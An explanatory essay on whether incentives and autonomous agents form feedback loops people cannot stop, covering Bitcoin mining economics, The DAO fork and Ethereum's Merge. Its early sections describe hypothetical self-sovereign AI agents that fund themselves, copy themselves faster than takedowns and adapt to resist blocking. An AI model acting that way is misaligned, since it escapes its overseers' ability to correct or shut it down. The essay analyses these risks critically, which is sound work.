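# Whether economic incentives and autonomous agents create feedback loops that people cannot easily stop

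## The argument and what it claims

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that leads back to the quantity it started from. In a reinforcing loop, growth in that quantity causes more growth, as when savings earn interest and that interest earns more interest. In a balancing loop, growth in the quantity has effects that reduce it. For example, high coffee prices encourage farmers to plant more coffee, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Most markets contain both kinds of loop, and which kind dominates can change over time.

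Some writers on cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence argue that behavioural incentives and autonomous agents could together create a reinforcing loop that grows until nobody can practically switch it off. A behavioural incentive is a reward that makes a behaviour more likely, whether it goes to people (money, tokens) or to software (a score, a training reward). An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. If the rewarded behaviour also enlarges the system that provides the reward, and nobody needs permission to take part, the system might keep running and growing regardless of what its makers want. Writers first made this argument about Bitcoin, the cryptocurrency launched in 2009, where the participants were mostly people. They now make it about AI agents that hold money, pay for their own computing and could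 copy themselves.

Both versions of the argument use a few technical terms. A blockchain is a record of transactions kept by many computers so that no single party can rewrite or halt it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *understanding public blockchain governance* explains that people describe blockchains as decentralised and immutable because exchange on them follows rules set by the software's protocol. A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. A wallet is the set of cryptographic keys that controls funds on a blockchain, and either a person or a program can hold the keys. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically when its conditions are met.

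Bitcoin also has miners, people and companies whose machines compete to add the next batch of transactions by repeatedly guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle. The winner receives newly issued bitcoins. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second across the network. The higher it is, the more an attacker would have to spend to rewrite the record of transactions.

### McConaghy's argument about Bitcoin

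Trent McConaghy, an engineer who built AI software for chip design before turning to blockchains, put the argument together in an essay for the blog of Ocean Protocol, a blockchain project. Infoshare's *Can Blockchains Go Rogue?* (2019) reprints that essay. The argument has three premises.

The first is that objectives are hard to specify. McConaghy's evidence is his own work on programs that designed analog circuits. One run produced circuits with dangling wires, so he added a rule that each node must have more than one connection. The next produced a wire carrying about a hundred times too much current, so he added a rule against that. After a dozen or so of these fixes, he gave up and looked for a way to capture his intentions implicitly. He then cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI has reason to get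 rid of humans, who might switch it off and whose atoms it could use. McConaghy argues that even a very stupid optimiser would do the same damage if it had the resources to keep growing.

The second premise is that a blockchain can pay people to pursue an objective. McConaghy explains the mechanism in an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 13*. About every ten minutes, somebody on the Bitcoin network received what was then 12.5 new bitcoins, and each miner's chance of winning was proportional to the security they added. This payment rule was enough to get miners to buy machines, though nobody hired them or told them to. McConaghy therefore treats Bitcoin as an optimiser whose objective is security, measured by hash rate, with humans doing the work.

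Third, McConaghy argues that people could unplug an AI that runs in one place, but not one that runs as a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose rules are smart contracts). He relies on *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), in which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle calls Bitcoin a new form of life and writes that it "lives because it can pay people to keep it alive". Merkle adds that anyone anywhere can run a copy of the code, and that the network quickly discards any corrupted copy. He thinks Bitcoin would survive a nuclear war that destroyed half the planet.

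McConaghy concludes that Bitcoin is something like a stupid, unstoppable AI that turns electricity into security. He said it was on course to use more electricity than the United States by July 2019, which did not happen. As a remedy, he proposes designing incentives better before launch, a discipline he calls token engineering.

One step in the argument is faulty because he treats maximising hash rate and maximising electricity use as the same thing. The rule pays for hash rate, and miners have to buy electricity to produce it. A miner gains nothing from using more power per guess, and has good reason to switch off once the power bill exceeds the reward. The supposedly runaway mechanism therefore contains a balancing loop.

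The quotation from Merkle also stops too early. A few lines later, Merkle writes that if Bitcoin's service becomes so obsolete that nobody will pay for it, Bitcoin will have no money to pay anyone and "it will starve to death". So he claimed only that Bitcoin is very hard to stop for as long as enough people want to use it.

Merkle explains how a system survives, but not how it grows. A system that covers its costs can stay the same size indefinitely. To grow, it needs some step that turns income into size and size back into income. McConaghy's three premises do not include such a step, but the AI version of the argument does.

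### Agents that could pay for themselves

AI agents also change who makes the decisions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, a 2026 chapter on payments between AI systems, contrasts a Bitcoin miner, which follows a fixed protocol, with an AI agent that can revise its plans, consult outside tools and choose whom to deal with. The chapter uses this contrast to explain why such agents need controls around them. It matters here because Bitcoin's growth depends on people who decide to buy more machines and can later decide to sell them, while in the newer argument software makes those decisions.

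The computer scientists Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the fullest statement of it. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties:

- operational independence: it carries out tasks without a person overseeing it in real time;
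- resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed human sponsor;
- persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other computers;
- adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

The definition's wording on persistence is more modest than Merkle's. It requires that shutdown by "any single actor" be practically difficult, so it would still hold even if several actors could manage it together.

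Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way to such an agent, each of which removes a way of stopping it. A Level 1 agent can use tools and work through long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment, so ending the process or revoking its credentials stops it. A Level 2 agent controls funds and earns at least what it costs to run. It still depends on one host, or on an account that requires somebody's identity, so shutting down the host disables it however much money it has. A Level 3 agent can rent new servers, transfer its keys and memory to them and resume work there, so other copies can continue after one is shut down. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own strategies and code, test the changes and undo the bad ones, which is meant to keep it running when platforms change their rules or try to block it.

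The threshold for Level 2 is self-funding, which means that expected revenue over a chosen period must at least equal operating cost. Operating cost includes the charges for running the AI model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. A sponsor's subsidy does not count as revenue. For Level 3, copies must appear faster than people remove them. The takedown rate is the share of running copies that people remove in a given period.

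Qu and colleagues consider only agents that keep the goal a developer gave them, such as steady revenue, so the argument doesn't require an agent that rebels. McConaghy's first premise applies here, because "earn money" leaves out most of what the developer had in mind. An agent that adjusts its tactics to increase its income may find that spam or phishing earns more than honest freelance work. Qu and colleagues think that training an agent to respect law and ethics makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

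### A worked example

The two conditions look separate, but the agent's daily surplus connects them. An invented example makes this easier to see.

Suppose an agent costs $2 a day to run and earns $3, which leaves $1. Setting up a copy costs $10, so each agent can fund a copy every ten days. If the agents pool their money, 100 of them save $100 a day and buy ten copies with it, and the population grows by 10% a day. Now suppose people find and remove 5% of the agents daily. Net growth falls to 5% a day and the population doubles in about 14 days. If people remove 15% instead, it shrinks by 5% a day and halves in about 14 days. The general rule is:

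daily growth rate = (earnings − running cost) ÷ cost of a copy − takedown rate

So people have to keep removing more than 10% of the agents each day, but they do not have to find them all at once. Delay makes this harder. If nobody starts for thirty days, 100 agents become about 1,700, and removing 15% on the first day means finding roughly 260 copies instead of 15.

Growth also depends on where the agents' money is kept. Suppose each agent saves in its own wallet, each new copy starts with nothing, and an agent's savings disappear when it is removed. Removing an agent on its ninth day then also eliminates nine dollars that could have funded new copies. With the same 5% takedown rate, the doubling time rises from 14 days to about 38, and removing about 7% of agents a day stops growth. A shared wallet avoids this loss but gives people another way to intervene, because whoever controls the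 wallet can empty it. Qu and colleagues discuss both arrangements, along with a hybrid in which each agent keeps its own wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the shared and hybrid versions to appear first because those versions make money for developers.

If competition then cuts earnings to $2, every agent still covers its running costs, so the self-funding condition still holds. But nothing is left over to pay for copies, so the population stops growing even if nobody removes any agents. At that point, even a 1% takedown rate makes it shrink.

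The copies would compete with each other, since they sell the same service to the same customers. Suppose those customers spend $30,000 a day on it in total. Up to 10,000 agents can earn $3 each, but at 15,000 they earn $2 each and growth stops. If people remove 5% of the agents each day, the population settles at 12,000. Each agent then earns $2.50, and the combined surplus pays for as many new copies as people remove.

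The balancing loop of a limited market therefore slows the reinforcing loop of copying. To keep growing, the agents would need a market that grows as fast as they do, or they would have to keep finding new ones. Their growth would then depend heavily on the adaptation that defines Level 4. Even without growth, the 15,000 agents can keep covering their costs for as long as customers keep paying, if nobody removes them.

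### Four obstacles to stopping

"Cannot easily stop" can mean four different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The obstacle McConaghy and Merkle have in mind is that sometimes nobody can switch an agent off. Hu and Fangting (2026) take this furthest in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about AI agents whose owners die. The agent in their scenario pays its expenses from its own wallet and keeps its keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the person who deployed the agent cannot open. When the owner dies or loses the owner keys, the blockchain does not record the change and the agent keeps trading. If it could no longer pay for a transaction, it would freeze, but it would start again if anyone sent it funds, even decades later.

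The scenario is fictional, but the kinds of infrastructure it relies on exist. Real cases tend to be easier to stop. Hu and Fangting themselves mention The DAO, a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain that people did halt in 2016, though only by making a contested change to the rules of the whole network. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that blockchains only obscure who has control, because users still have to trust mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing) not to collude, and foundations to coordinate development fairly. On this view, people can stop such a system, but many of them have to act together, and the difficulty is getting them to agree.

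A second possibility is that the switch works and everyone knows where it is, but those who could use it profit from leaving it alone. In the worked example, part of each agent's $2 running cost is income for a cloud company, which therefore has a financial reason to keep 10,000 agents running. Better shutdown technology would not help much with this, because the company's incentives to act would have to change.

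Speed is a separate problem. People may be willing and able to intervene but still act too late, as in the thirty-day delay above. Financial exchanges deal with this through circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. With a circuit breaker, nobody has to react during the crisis, but somebody has to choose the quantity and the limit beforehand.

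The power to stop a loop is no use if nobody notices the loop. A server company that is able and willing to shut agents off will not do so if they look like ordinary customers who pay on time. A circuit breaker doesn't help either, because nobody is measuring what is growing.

All four obstacles appear in the arithmetic as the same low takedown rate, so people could not tell from a count of surviving agents which obstacle they were facing.

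### Objections to the argument

Qu and colleagues consider several objections to the idea that self-sovereign agents will emerge and matter, and reject them all. Some of their replies are much stronger than others.

The most obvious objection is that agents will not earn enough to cover their costs. Qu and colleagues accept this for the near term; in April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. But they reply that an agent need only be profitable in some narrow line of work, or some of the time, and that models and servers keep getting cheaper. This is a fair answer to the claim that such an agent is impossible. An agent with savings can wait out an unprofitable month, and the frozen kind that Hu and Fangting imagine could wait far longer.

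Cheaper models do not adequately explain how an agent could grow, because they also reduce its competitors' costs. A customer who can run the same model for $2 has little reason to pay an agent $3. To keep a surplus, the agent needs an advantage that others cannot copy, which may be difficult if it expands by copying itself.

There are also few cases to learn from. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) classifies blockchain AI projects and places tokenised agents that fund themselves from on-chain revenue among the areas with the fewest projects. This may mean the idea fails, or only that few people have tried it. The paper presents the gap as an opportunity.

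Another objection is that cloud providers, platforms and governments have too much control for such agents to persist. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread across providers and jurisdictions, and that a cryptographic wallet makes it less dependent on any one institution. They conclude that centralized control affects how common these agents are, but not whether they exist.

Owning a wallet gives an agent less autonomy than Qu and colleagues suggest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, separates intelligence autonomy (how well a system can decide for itself) from execution autonomy (whether anyone can stop it from running). A wallet provides neither, since an operator can still shut down the model or the servers the agent relies on. A defender of Qu and colleagues could point to what *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) calls permissionless compute,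 computing power that anyone, including a smart contract, can buy without an account or a company's consent. That would solve the problem of servers, but the problem of models is harder, because the agent would have to run a model whose files anyone can download and do without those that companies run only on their own computers.

Even if they are right about whether the agents will exist, they have conceded that takedowns affect how common the agents are, and for most purposes people care more about that. In the worked example, raising the takedown rate from 5% to 15% counts as a change in prevalence only, yet it causes a population that would have doubled every two weeks to die out.

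Qu and colleagues offer two motives for building an agent that its developer cannot control. First, platforms can suspend accounts and change their policies, so a developer's income is safer if the agent depends on no single platform. Second, some people will release agents as open-ended experiments, much as Bitcoin began. The second motive is more convincing. A developer who wants income will want to keep collecting it, which favours the shared and hybrid wallets that Qu and colleagues expect to come first. These wallets keep a person connected to the agent who may be able to stop it and whom the law can hold liable. Agents without an owner would come mainly from experimenters, ideologues and criminals, and Qu and colleagues are probably right that the threat of liability would not deter all of them.

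The last objection is that self-sovereign agents will be too rare to matter. Qu and colleagues reply that early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains all looked marginal at first but had lasting effects. These examples are a good reason not to dismiss something because there is little of it yet, but all three became common, so they don't show that something which stays rare will be important. Agents that stayed rare would be important only if each copy could do serious harm on its own. A dozen unstoppable agents that could break into banks would be an emergency even if they never earned money or copied themselves, but a dozen that wrote blog posts for two dollars a day would not matter much.

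## Bitcoin mining and the changes made to Ethereum

Bitcoin has paid strangers to run machines since 2009, which makes it the longest test of the argument so far. Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, started with the same kind of mining, but its users later abandoned it. Bitcoin may therefore persist because of the mechanism itself, or because the people who could change it choose not to.

### How mining works

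A miner gathers pending transactions into a block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a hash function, whose output nobody can predict without computing it. If the output falls below a target, the block is valid and the miner sends it to the rest of the network. If not, the miner changes the number and tries again. Every guess has the same tiny chance of success, so a miner's chance of finding the next block depends on their share of the computing power.

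The miner who finds a valid block collects the block reward. Most of it is the subsidy, a set number of new bitcoins, and the rest is fees from the people whose transactions are in the block. The subsidy began at 50 bitcoins and halves every 210,000 blocks, which takes about four years. It has been 3.125 bitcoins since April 2024 and should drop to 1.5625 in about April 2028.

Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment prevents additional mining machines from speeding up the creation of blocks and new coins. Difficulty measures how many guesses it takes, on average, to find a block. After every 2,016 blocks, the software compares the time those blocks took with a target of two weeks, or ten minutes per block, and changes the difficulty in proportion.

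BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) records one such change, on 27 November 2026. The previous 2,016 blocks had taken 13.0 days, an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds each, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%. The expected subsidy for hardware making a quadrillion guesses per second (one petahash) fell by 7.08%, from 0.000466 to 0.000433 bitcoin a day, because other miners had switched on more machines. Two weeks earlier, the difficulty had fallen by 9.13% because blocks had averaged about 11 minutes.

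### Which links reinforce and which balance

One miner can earn money, buy machines and earn more, but this reinforcing loop cannot work for all miners together. They share about 450 new bitcoins a day however many machines they run, so one miner's gain reduces the others' income. Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout* reports that the economist and Bitcoin advocate Saifedean Ammous calls mining "a zero-sum game" for this reason. The copying agents in the earlier worked example ran into the same limit when their customers had only $30,000 a day to spend.

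A reinforcing loop would have to run through the price of bitcoin. A higher price makes mining more profitable, so miners add machines, which makes the record of transactions harder to attack. The loop would be complete if buyers valued the extra protection enough to bid up the price again. McConaghy's premises leave out this growth step, and there is little sign of it in the recent figures. By BTC Mining Markets' count, average computing power was about 7.6% higher between 14 and 27 November 2026 than in the preceding period, while the price fell from $64,115 to $59,864. Two weeks of data cannot settle the matter, but once a network is already very expensive to attack, it is hard to see why a buyer would pay much for slightly more protection.

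Speculation is a more plausible source of a feedback loop, since rising prices attract people who expect prices to rise further. But this happens in many markets and doesn't depend on miners.

Miners also compete through better hardware. A miner who buys more efficient chips can make more guesses for the same electricity, which raises the difficulty and pushes rivals to upgrade as well. This loop increases the hash rate much more than it increases electricity use. *Myth*, by the investment company 21shares, reports that computing power grew roughly sixfold between 2021 and 2025, while electricity use only doubled. 21shares sells Bitcoin investments, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the direction is not in doubt. For years, McConaghy's objective, security measured by hash rate, has grown faster than the electricity use he feared.

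Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment makes blocks harder to find when miners join and easier to find when they leave. The second effect matters more to whether people can stop the network. Suppose half the mining machines shut down and the difficulty stayed the same. Blocks would take twenty minutes instead of ten, people would wait longer for their payments, some would lose confidence and sell, and the lower price would drive out more miners. The adjustment interrupts this collapse by making blocks easier to find, so each remaining machine earns about twice as many bitcoins. It can come late, however, because the software adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which take four weeks instead of two when half the machines are gone.

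### The most that miners can spend on electricity

Miners as a group cannot go on paying more for electricity than they earn. This gives a limit:

maximum electricity per day = (blocks per day × reward per block × price of a bitcoin) ÷ price of a kilowatt-hour

At ten minutes per block, Bitcoin miners produce 144 blocks a day. They receive 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or 450 a day, excluding transaction fees. If a bitcoin sells for $100,000, that is $45 million a day. If miners spend all of it on electricity at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, they can buy 900 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day, or about 330 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

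The number of machines doesn't appear in the formula. If it doubled, the hash rate would double and each machine would earn half as much after the next adjustment, but the total that miners could spend would stay the same. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Difficulty Set For Another 3% Drop* concludes that, between halvings, miners' income from the subsidy varies only with the dollar price of bitcoin.

At the bitcoin price on 27 November 2026, $59,864, and with fees adding 0.61%, miners earn about $27.1 million a day. That would buy 542 GWh of electricity a day, or 198 TWh a year. A month earlier, when a bitcoin cost $81,287, the same calculation gave about 269 TWh. The fall in price reduced the most electricity miners could buy with their earnings by about a quarter, without a ban on mining.

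The limit also applies to each machine. At the November price and difficulty, a petahash per second earns about $26 a day including fees, enough to buy 522 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A machine that needs more than about 21.7 joules per trillion guesses therefore costs more to run than it earns. Its owner can find cheaper electricity or switch it off.

In a talk reported by TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026), Alexander Neumueller of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that miners were actually using about 190 TWh a year in December 2025, up from 138 TWh in June 2024. This is the latest Cambridge estimate, but it is preliminary and rests largely on a survey of companies with a little more than half of the network's computing power. The ceiling was near 296 TWh in December 2025, when a bitcoin cost roughly $90,000, compared with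 198 TWh in November 2026. Miners in December 2025 were therefore using about two-thirds of the electricity they could have afforded at five cents per kilowatt-hour.

Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that its index assumes miners run only profitable hardware, so the index is not independent evidence of whether miners respect the limit. The survey is a better check. Comparisons across years also need some care because Cambridge revises its older estimates. Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?* describes how better hardware data led Cambridge to lower its figure for 2021 consumption from 104 TWh to about 89 TWh in August 2023. The only figure for mid-2026 is Ammous's, somewhere in the high 130s.

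The table compares these estimates, and one for July 2019 from the launch of the Cambridge index, with upper limits calculated from approximate market prices. The limits assume electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour and exclude fees.

| Period | New bitcoins per day | Approximate price | Ceiling (TWh a year) | Estimated use (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 1,800 | $11,000 | 145 | 53 |
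| 2021 | 900 | $47,000 | 309 | 89 |
| June 2024 | 450 | $65,000 | 214 | 138 |
| December 2025 | 450 | $90,000 | 296 | 190 |
| Mid-2026 | 450 | $58,400 | 192 | high 130s |

In 2021 the price of bitcoin had risen faster than miners could obtain machines, so they spent less than a third of their income on power and made very large profits. The gap between their income and their power costs has since mostly closed. At 2021 prices, miners could have tripled their electricity use before its cost exceeded their income, but at mid-2026 prices they could not have increased it by even half.

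The formula gives only a rough ceiling. Cheap power raises it. At three cents, the November figure is about 330 TWh, although the cost of machines would stop miners from using that much. Miners can also run at a loss for a while. CoinShares, an investment firm that analyses the industry, calculated that listed miners spent an average of about $75,500 in cash per bitcoin in the second quarter of 2026. Bitcoin ended that quarter at $58,400. Asianet Newsable reports that one of these miners, Core Scientific, kept loss-making machines running because it had already contracted to pay for the power. Miners switch off when they expect losses to continue and their contracts allow it, which can take months.

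### The forecast for July 2019

McConaghy's 2018 claim that Bitcoin would use more electricity than the United States by July 2019 was already in circulation. A December 2017 article in Naked Capitalism (2017) gave the same date and also forecast that Bitcoin would need as much electricity as the whole world by February 2020. Both forecasts assumed that Bitcoin would continue "at bitcoin's current growth rate". The world uses five or six times as much electricity as the United States, so together the forecasts imply that Bitcoin's consumption would repeatedly double in less than three months.

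CoinGeek's *Cambridge index tracks Bitcoin energy consumption in real time* gives the index's estimate at its launch in July 2019 as 53 TWh a year, with a range from 21 to 146. The United States uses about 4,000 TWh of electricity a year, so Bitcoin's use was a little over 1% of the American total, and under 4% even at the top of the range.

The forecasters had extrapolated from a boom. The price of a bitcoin rose from about $1,000 at the start of 2017 to nearly $20,000 in December, and miners were still buying machines to catch up with it. Both the price rise and the catch-up buying were temporary. During 2018 the price fell by about four-fifths from its peak, and Koomey noted in *Estimating Bitcoin Electricity Use* (2019) that by some estimates electricity use had begun to decline as well. He put the most reliable figures for June 2018 at about 0.2% of world consumption. Infoshare reprinted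 McConaghy's essay with the forecast unchanged in January 2019, after the fall in price and six months before the deadline.

Anyone could have caught the error at the time by applying the formula for the ceiling. Miners received 1,800 new bitcoins a day in July 2019. To buy 4,000 TWh a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour, they would have needed about $550 million a day. The forecast therefore implied a price of roughly $300,000 per bitcoin, when the actual price was about $11,000.

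McConaghy had some reason to worry. *Bitcoin and other PoW coins are an ESG nightmare* (2021), a critical study of seven mined cryptocurrencies, found that they consume resources in direct proportion to the value of their coins. The table shows that this is an overstatement, but miners do use more electricity when the price rises, because the reward is worth more, and nothing in Bitcoin's rules limits the price. Bitcoin's electricity consumption more than tripled between July 2019 and December 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025) put the 138 TWh used in 2024 at about 0.5% of world consumption. At today's subsidy, the price would have to reach about $1.2 million for Bitcoin to use as much electricity as the United States, and twice that after the 2028 halving.

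### China's mining ban

In May 2021, China's State Council announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Somewhat under half of the network's computing power was in China at the time. Provincial governments ordered mines to close over the following weeks, and in September national agencies widened the ban and declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal.

Computing power fell by about half, from roughly 180 exahashes (quintillion guesses) per second in mid-May to under 90 in early July. By December it had returned to its earlier peak.

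The difficulty adjustment helps explain the speed of the recovery. Blocks slowed to almost 14 minutes on average in the second half of June, and on 3 July the difficulty dropped by about 28%, the largest fall in Bitcoin's history. A machine in Texas or Kazakhstan then earned nearly 39% more bitcoin than the day before, for the same electricity. The Chinese government had in effect raised the income of every foreign miner, which gave Chinese owners a strong reason to ship their machines abroad.

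*The Last Cheap Watt* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes how miners moved to North America, Latin America, Central Asia and Africa. The United States gained the most, and Earthjustice (2022), an environmental law organisation, reported an estimate that 38% of Bitcoin mining took place there by October 2022. Some miners stayed in China and hid their operations, and by January 2022 survey data again placed about a fifth of the network's computing power there.

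China aimed to eliminate mining within its own borders, and at first it largely succeeded. The episode is evidence about a single country acting alone. It also resembles the worked example of the copying agents, in which removing a large share of them once has little effect unless people keep removing them. China removed half of the network in two months, and nobody continued the removal after that.

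A group of countries would have more power over Bitcoin than a single country. The top three held about 65.6% of computing power in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures cited by ChinaTechNews. If all three closed their mines just after a difficulty adjustment, each block would take about 29 minutes and the next adjustment would come after about 41 days. Bitcoin would be slow and expensive to use until then. After the adjustment, blocks would return to their normal pace and the remaining miners would earn almost three times as many bitcoins per machine as before the closures. To make the shutdown last, the group would have to keep adding countries as the machines moved.

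The idle machines would be the more serious threat. They would outnumber the working ones by nearly two to one, so governments that seized enough of them could switch them back on and outvote everyone else on which transactions to include. This is unlikely because governments would have to cooperate closely and confiscate hardware on a very large scale, but the possibility qualifies Merkle's claim that Bitcoin cannot be stopped.

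### A better offer from AI companies

Since about 2024, AI companies have been bidding for the electricity that miners use. Wu (2026) explains in *Where AI meets blockchain* that mining chips cannot run AI, but mining companies can offer buildings, cooling and, most importantly, grid connections, which now take three to five years to obtain. Across 11 listed companies, Wu counts about 2,700 megawatts committed to AI, which could otherwise have supported 10–16% of Bitcoin's computing power.

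Bitcoin mining companies are switching to AI work because it earns them more. CoinShares estimates that it brings in about $1.5 million in profit per megawatt each year, against $0.5 million for mining. The Block's *Bitcoin price recovery unlikely to lure AI-focused miners back, CoinShares says* (2026) reports that Core Scientific paid nearly $42 million to cancel an order for new mining machines. Keel stopped mining in June 2026, IREN plans to stop by the end of the year, and Cipher Digital will probably follow by the end of 2027. Some companies have signed leases of 15 years or more, so CoinShares doubts that a higher bitcoin price would bring them back to mining.

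Miners' move to AI has had only a modest effect on the network so far. Difficulty set a record of almost 156 trillion on 29 October 2025, and at the end of November 2026 it was 7% lower. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* calls this the longest stretch without a new record, longer than the one after China's ban. AI is only part of the cause, because the price of bitcoin also fell heavily over the same year. CoinShares considers the decline consistent with earlier slumps after halvings. Listed companies are also not typical of the industry. In the Cambridge survey that TheEnergyMag reports, only about 10% of miners had moved any power to AI, though more than 40% of the rest were definitely looking into it.

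The miners' behavior matters most to the argument about unstoppable loops. Some miners have now left Bitcoin for a higher bidder, and they spent considerable money to do so. Each miner stays with Bitcoin only while mining is the best use of that miner's electricity.

Competition for power does not stop the network, and neither did China's ban. When miners leave, the difficulty adjustment again raises the earnings of those who remain, and Wu notes that newer, more efficient miners replaced the departing capacity during 2025. But the two pressures differ in how long they last. The ban left the reward unchanged, so miners could move their machines to another country and still earn it. Competition from AI companies raises the return that mining has to match wherever those companies want the same electricity. It does not reduce electricity use, because the AI servers will use the same grid connections.

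### The theft from The DAO

Ethereum launched in 2015 with mining much like Bitcoin's, and within a year its users had to decide whether to override a program running on it. The program, called The DAO, was a smart contract that worked as an investment fund. People sent it ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. By the end of May 2016 it held about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million and close to 14% of all ether.

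Because of a flaw in its code, The DAO sent investors their withdrawals before updating their balances. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited this with a contract that responded to each payment by starting another withdrawal before the balance changed. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million.

No one had the authority to halt The DAO or reverse a payment. But its rules put the attacker's ether into a new fund, from which nobody could withdraw for about four weeks. This delay gave people time to respond, although its designers had intended it for other purposes. Volunteers used part of the time to drain most of the remaining ether through the same flaw, so that no one else could steal it.

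Developers first proposed that miners refuse to process the attacker's transactions. They dropped the plan when researchers showed that anyone could exploit it to clog the network. The alternative was a hard fork, a rule change that makes the new software incompatible with the old. This fork would move The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could reclaim it.

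Supporters argued that the theft was large enough to damage Ethereum itself and that its users had the right to agree on a remedy. Opponents replied that the point of a smart contract was that nobody could overrule it, and that rescuing wealthy investors would invite demands for more rescues. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87% of the vote favoured the fork, but the votes represented only around 5% of all ether. The developers of the most popular software used the result to choose its default setting, which users could change, although few people change defaults.

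The fork took effect on 20 July 2016, and most miners, exchanges and users adopted it. A minority refused and continued with the original chain, which they named Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept the stolen ether on that chain. An exchange began trading Ethereum Classic's coins within days, and the chain still exists.

In 33 days, people reversed the outcome of a program that its makers had presented as beyond anyone's control. They needed a deadline, a small group of developers whom most users trusted, and a loss so large that doing nothing would also be costly. They moved most of the users, and therefore most of the value, to a different chain, without needing everyone's consent or switching anything off on the original.

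### Ethereum's switch away from mining

Ethereum's second change altered the incentive itself. On 15 September 2022, in an upgrade called the Merge, the network replaced mining with proof of stake. Validators now deposit at least 32 ether for the right to propose and check blocks. The software chooses among them at random and pays them in ether. A validator who signs contradictory blocks loses part of the deposit. An attacker therefore has to risk a large amount of ether, rather than buy machines and power as on Bitcoin.

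Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026) puts the network's electricity use at 7.87 GWh a year. For the underlying study, *Ethereum After the Merge*, Neumueller worked from the bottom up, finding out where the network's computers are, what hardware they use and what kind of electricity supplies them. The computers used an average of 105 watts each, according to Coinspeaker's *After the Merge, CCAF's ESG Findings* (2026), which also reports that demand fell from 2.4 gigawatts before the switch to about 0.9 megawatts after it, a reduction of more than 99.9%. The figure for demand before the switch is less certain because nobody audited the miners' machines in the same way, but even if it were twice the true value, the reduction would still exceed 99.9%.

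The Merge is a good test of McConaghy's view that designers must get incentives right before launch, because Ethereum still pays strangers for security. Ethereum's users corrected its incentives seven years after launch, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. The new incentive also has a balancing loop, since the return on each deposited ether falls as people deposit more.

The change took years of preparation. Ethereum's developers had said early on that they intended to leave mining, so nobody could claim to have bought machines on a promise that it would last. In 2015 they added code called the difficulty bomb, which would gradually slow mining until almost no new blocks were produced. They postponed it several times, but with it in place, mining would eventually stall unless someone changed the software. Anyone who wanted to keep the old system would therefore have to write and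 distribute modified software, just like anyone who wanted to replace it.

In December 2020, Ethereum's developers launched a proof-of-stake chain that ran beside the mined one without handling ordinary transactions. Early validators locked up ether without knowing when they could withdraw it, which gave them a strong financial interest in completing the switch. Several independent teams wrote the software and rehearsed the change on test networks during 2022. In August, Circle and Tether, the companies behind the main dollar-backed tokens on Ethereum, announced that they would support only the new chain. Any surviving mined version would then contain tokens with a face value of billions of dollars that nobody would redeem.

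Miners had a motive to resist the Merge because it would end their income from Ethereum, but they could not block it. Validators produced the blocks afterward, so the upgrade didn't depend on the miners' consent. Some miners moved to Ethereum Classic, others sold their graphics cards, and a group launched a mined version of Ethereum that attracted little use.

Proof of stake may have made Ethereum easier to interrupt. Coinspeaker reports that much of the network runs in a few countries and that a small number of cloud companies host a notable part of it. Those companies could disconnect the computers they host, whereas a Bitcoin miner would keep its machines in a private warehouse. However, Wu points out that neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum went down during any cloud outage in 2025.

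### Why Bitcoin's users have not made a similar change

Bitcoin's users can technically change its rules, and they did so in an emergency in August 2010, when somebody exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins. There should never be more than 21 million. Developers published corrected software within hours, and miners who adopted it built a new chain that overtook the faulty one. Nobody needed persuading, because Bitcoin was tiny at the time and every honest holder would have lost from the bug.

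Abandoning mining would be a much more divisive change. In March 2022 Greenpeace USA and other environmental groups started a campaign called Change the Code, which pressed developers, miners and large investors to make that change, but nothing came of it. Many holders regard mining as what makes Bitcoin trustworthy, because it ties the record of transactions to a real-world cost. They also object that proof of stake gives influence to people who already own the most coins. Bitcoin's users were attracted by rules that stayed the same, unlike most of Ethereum's users, who had joined a project that promised to keep changing.

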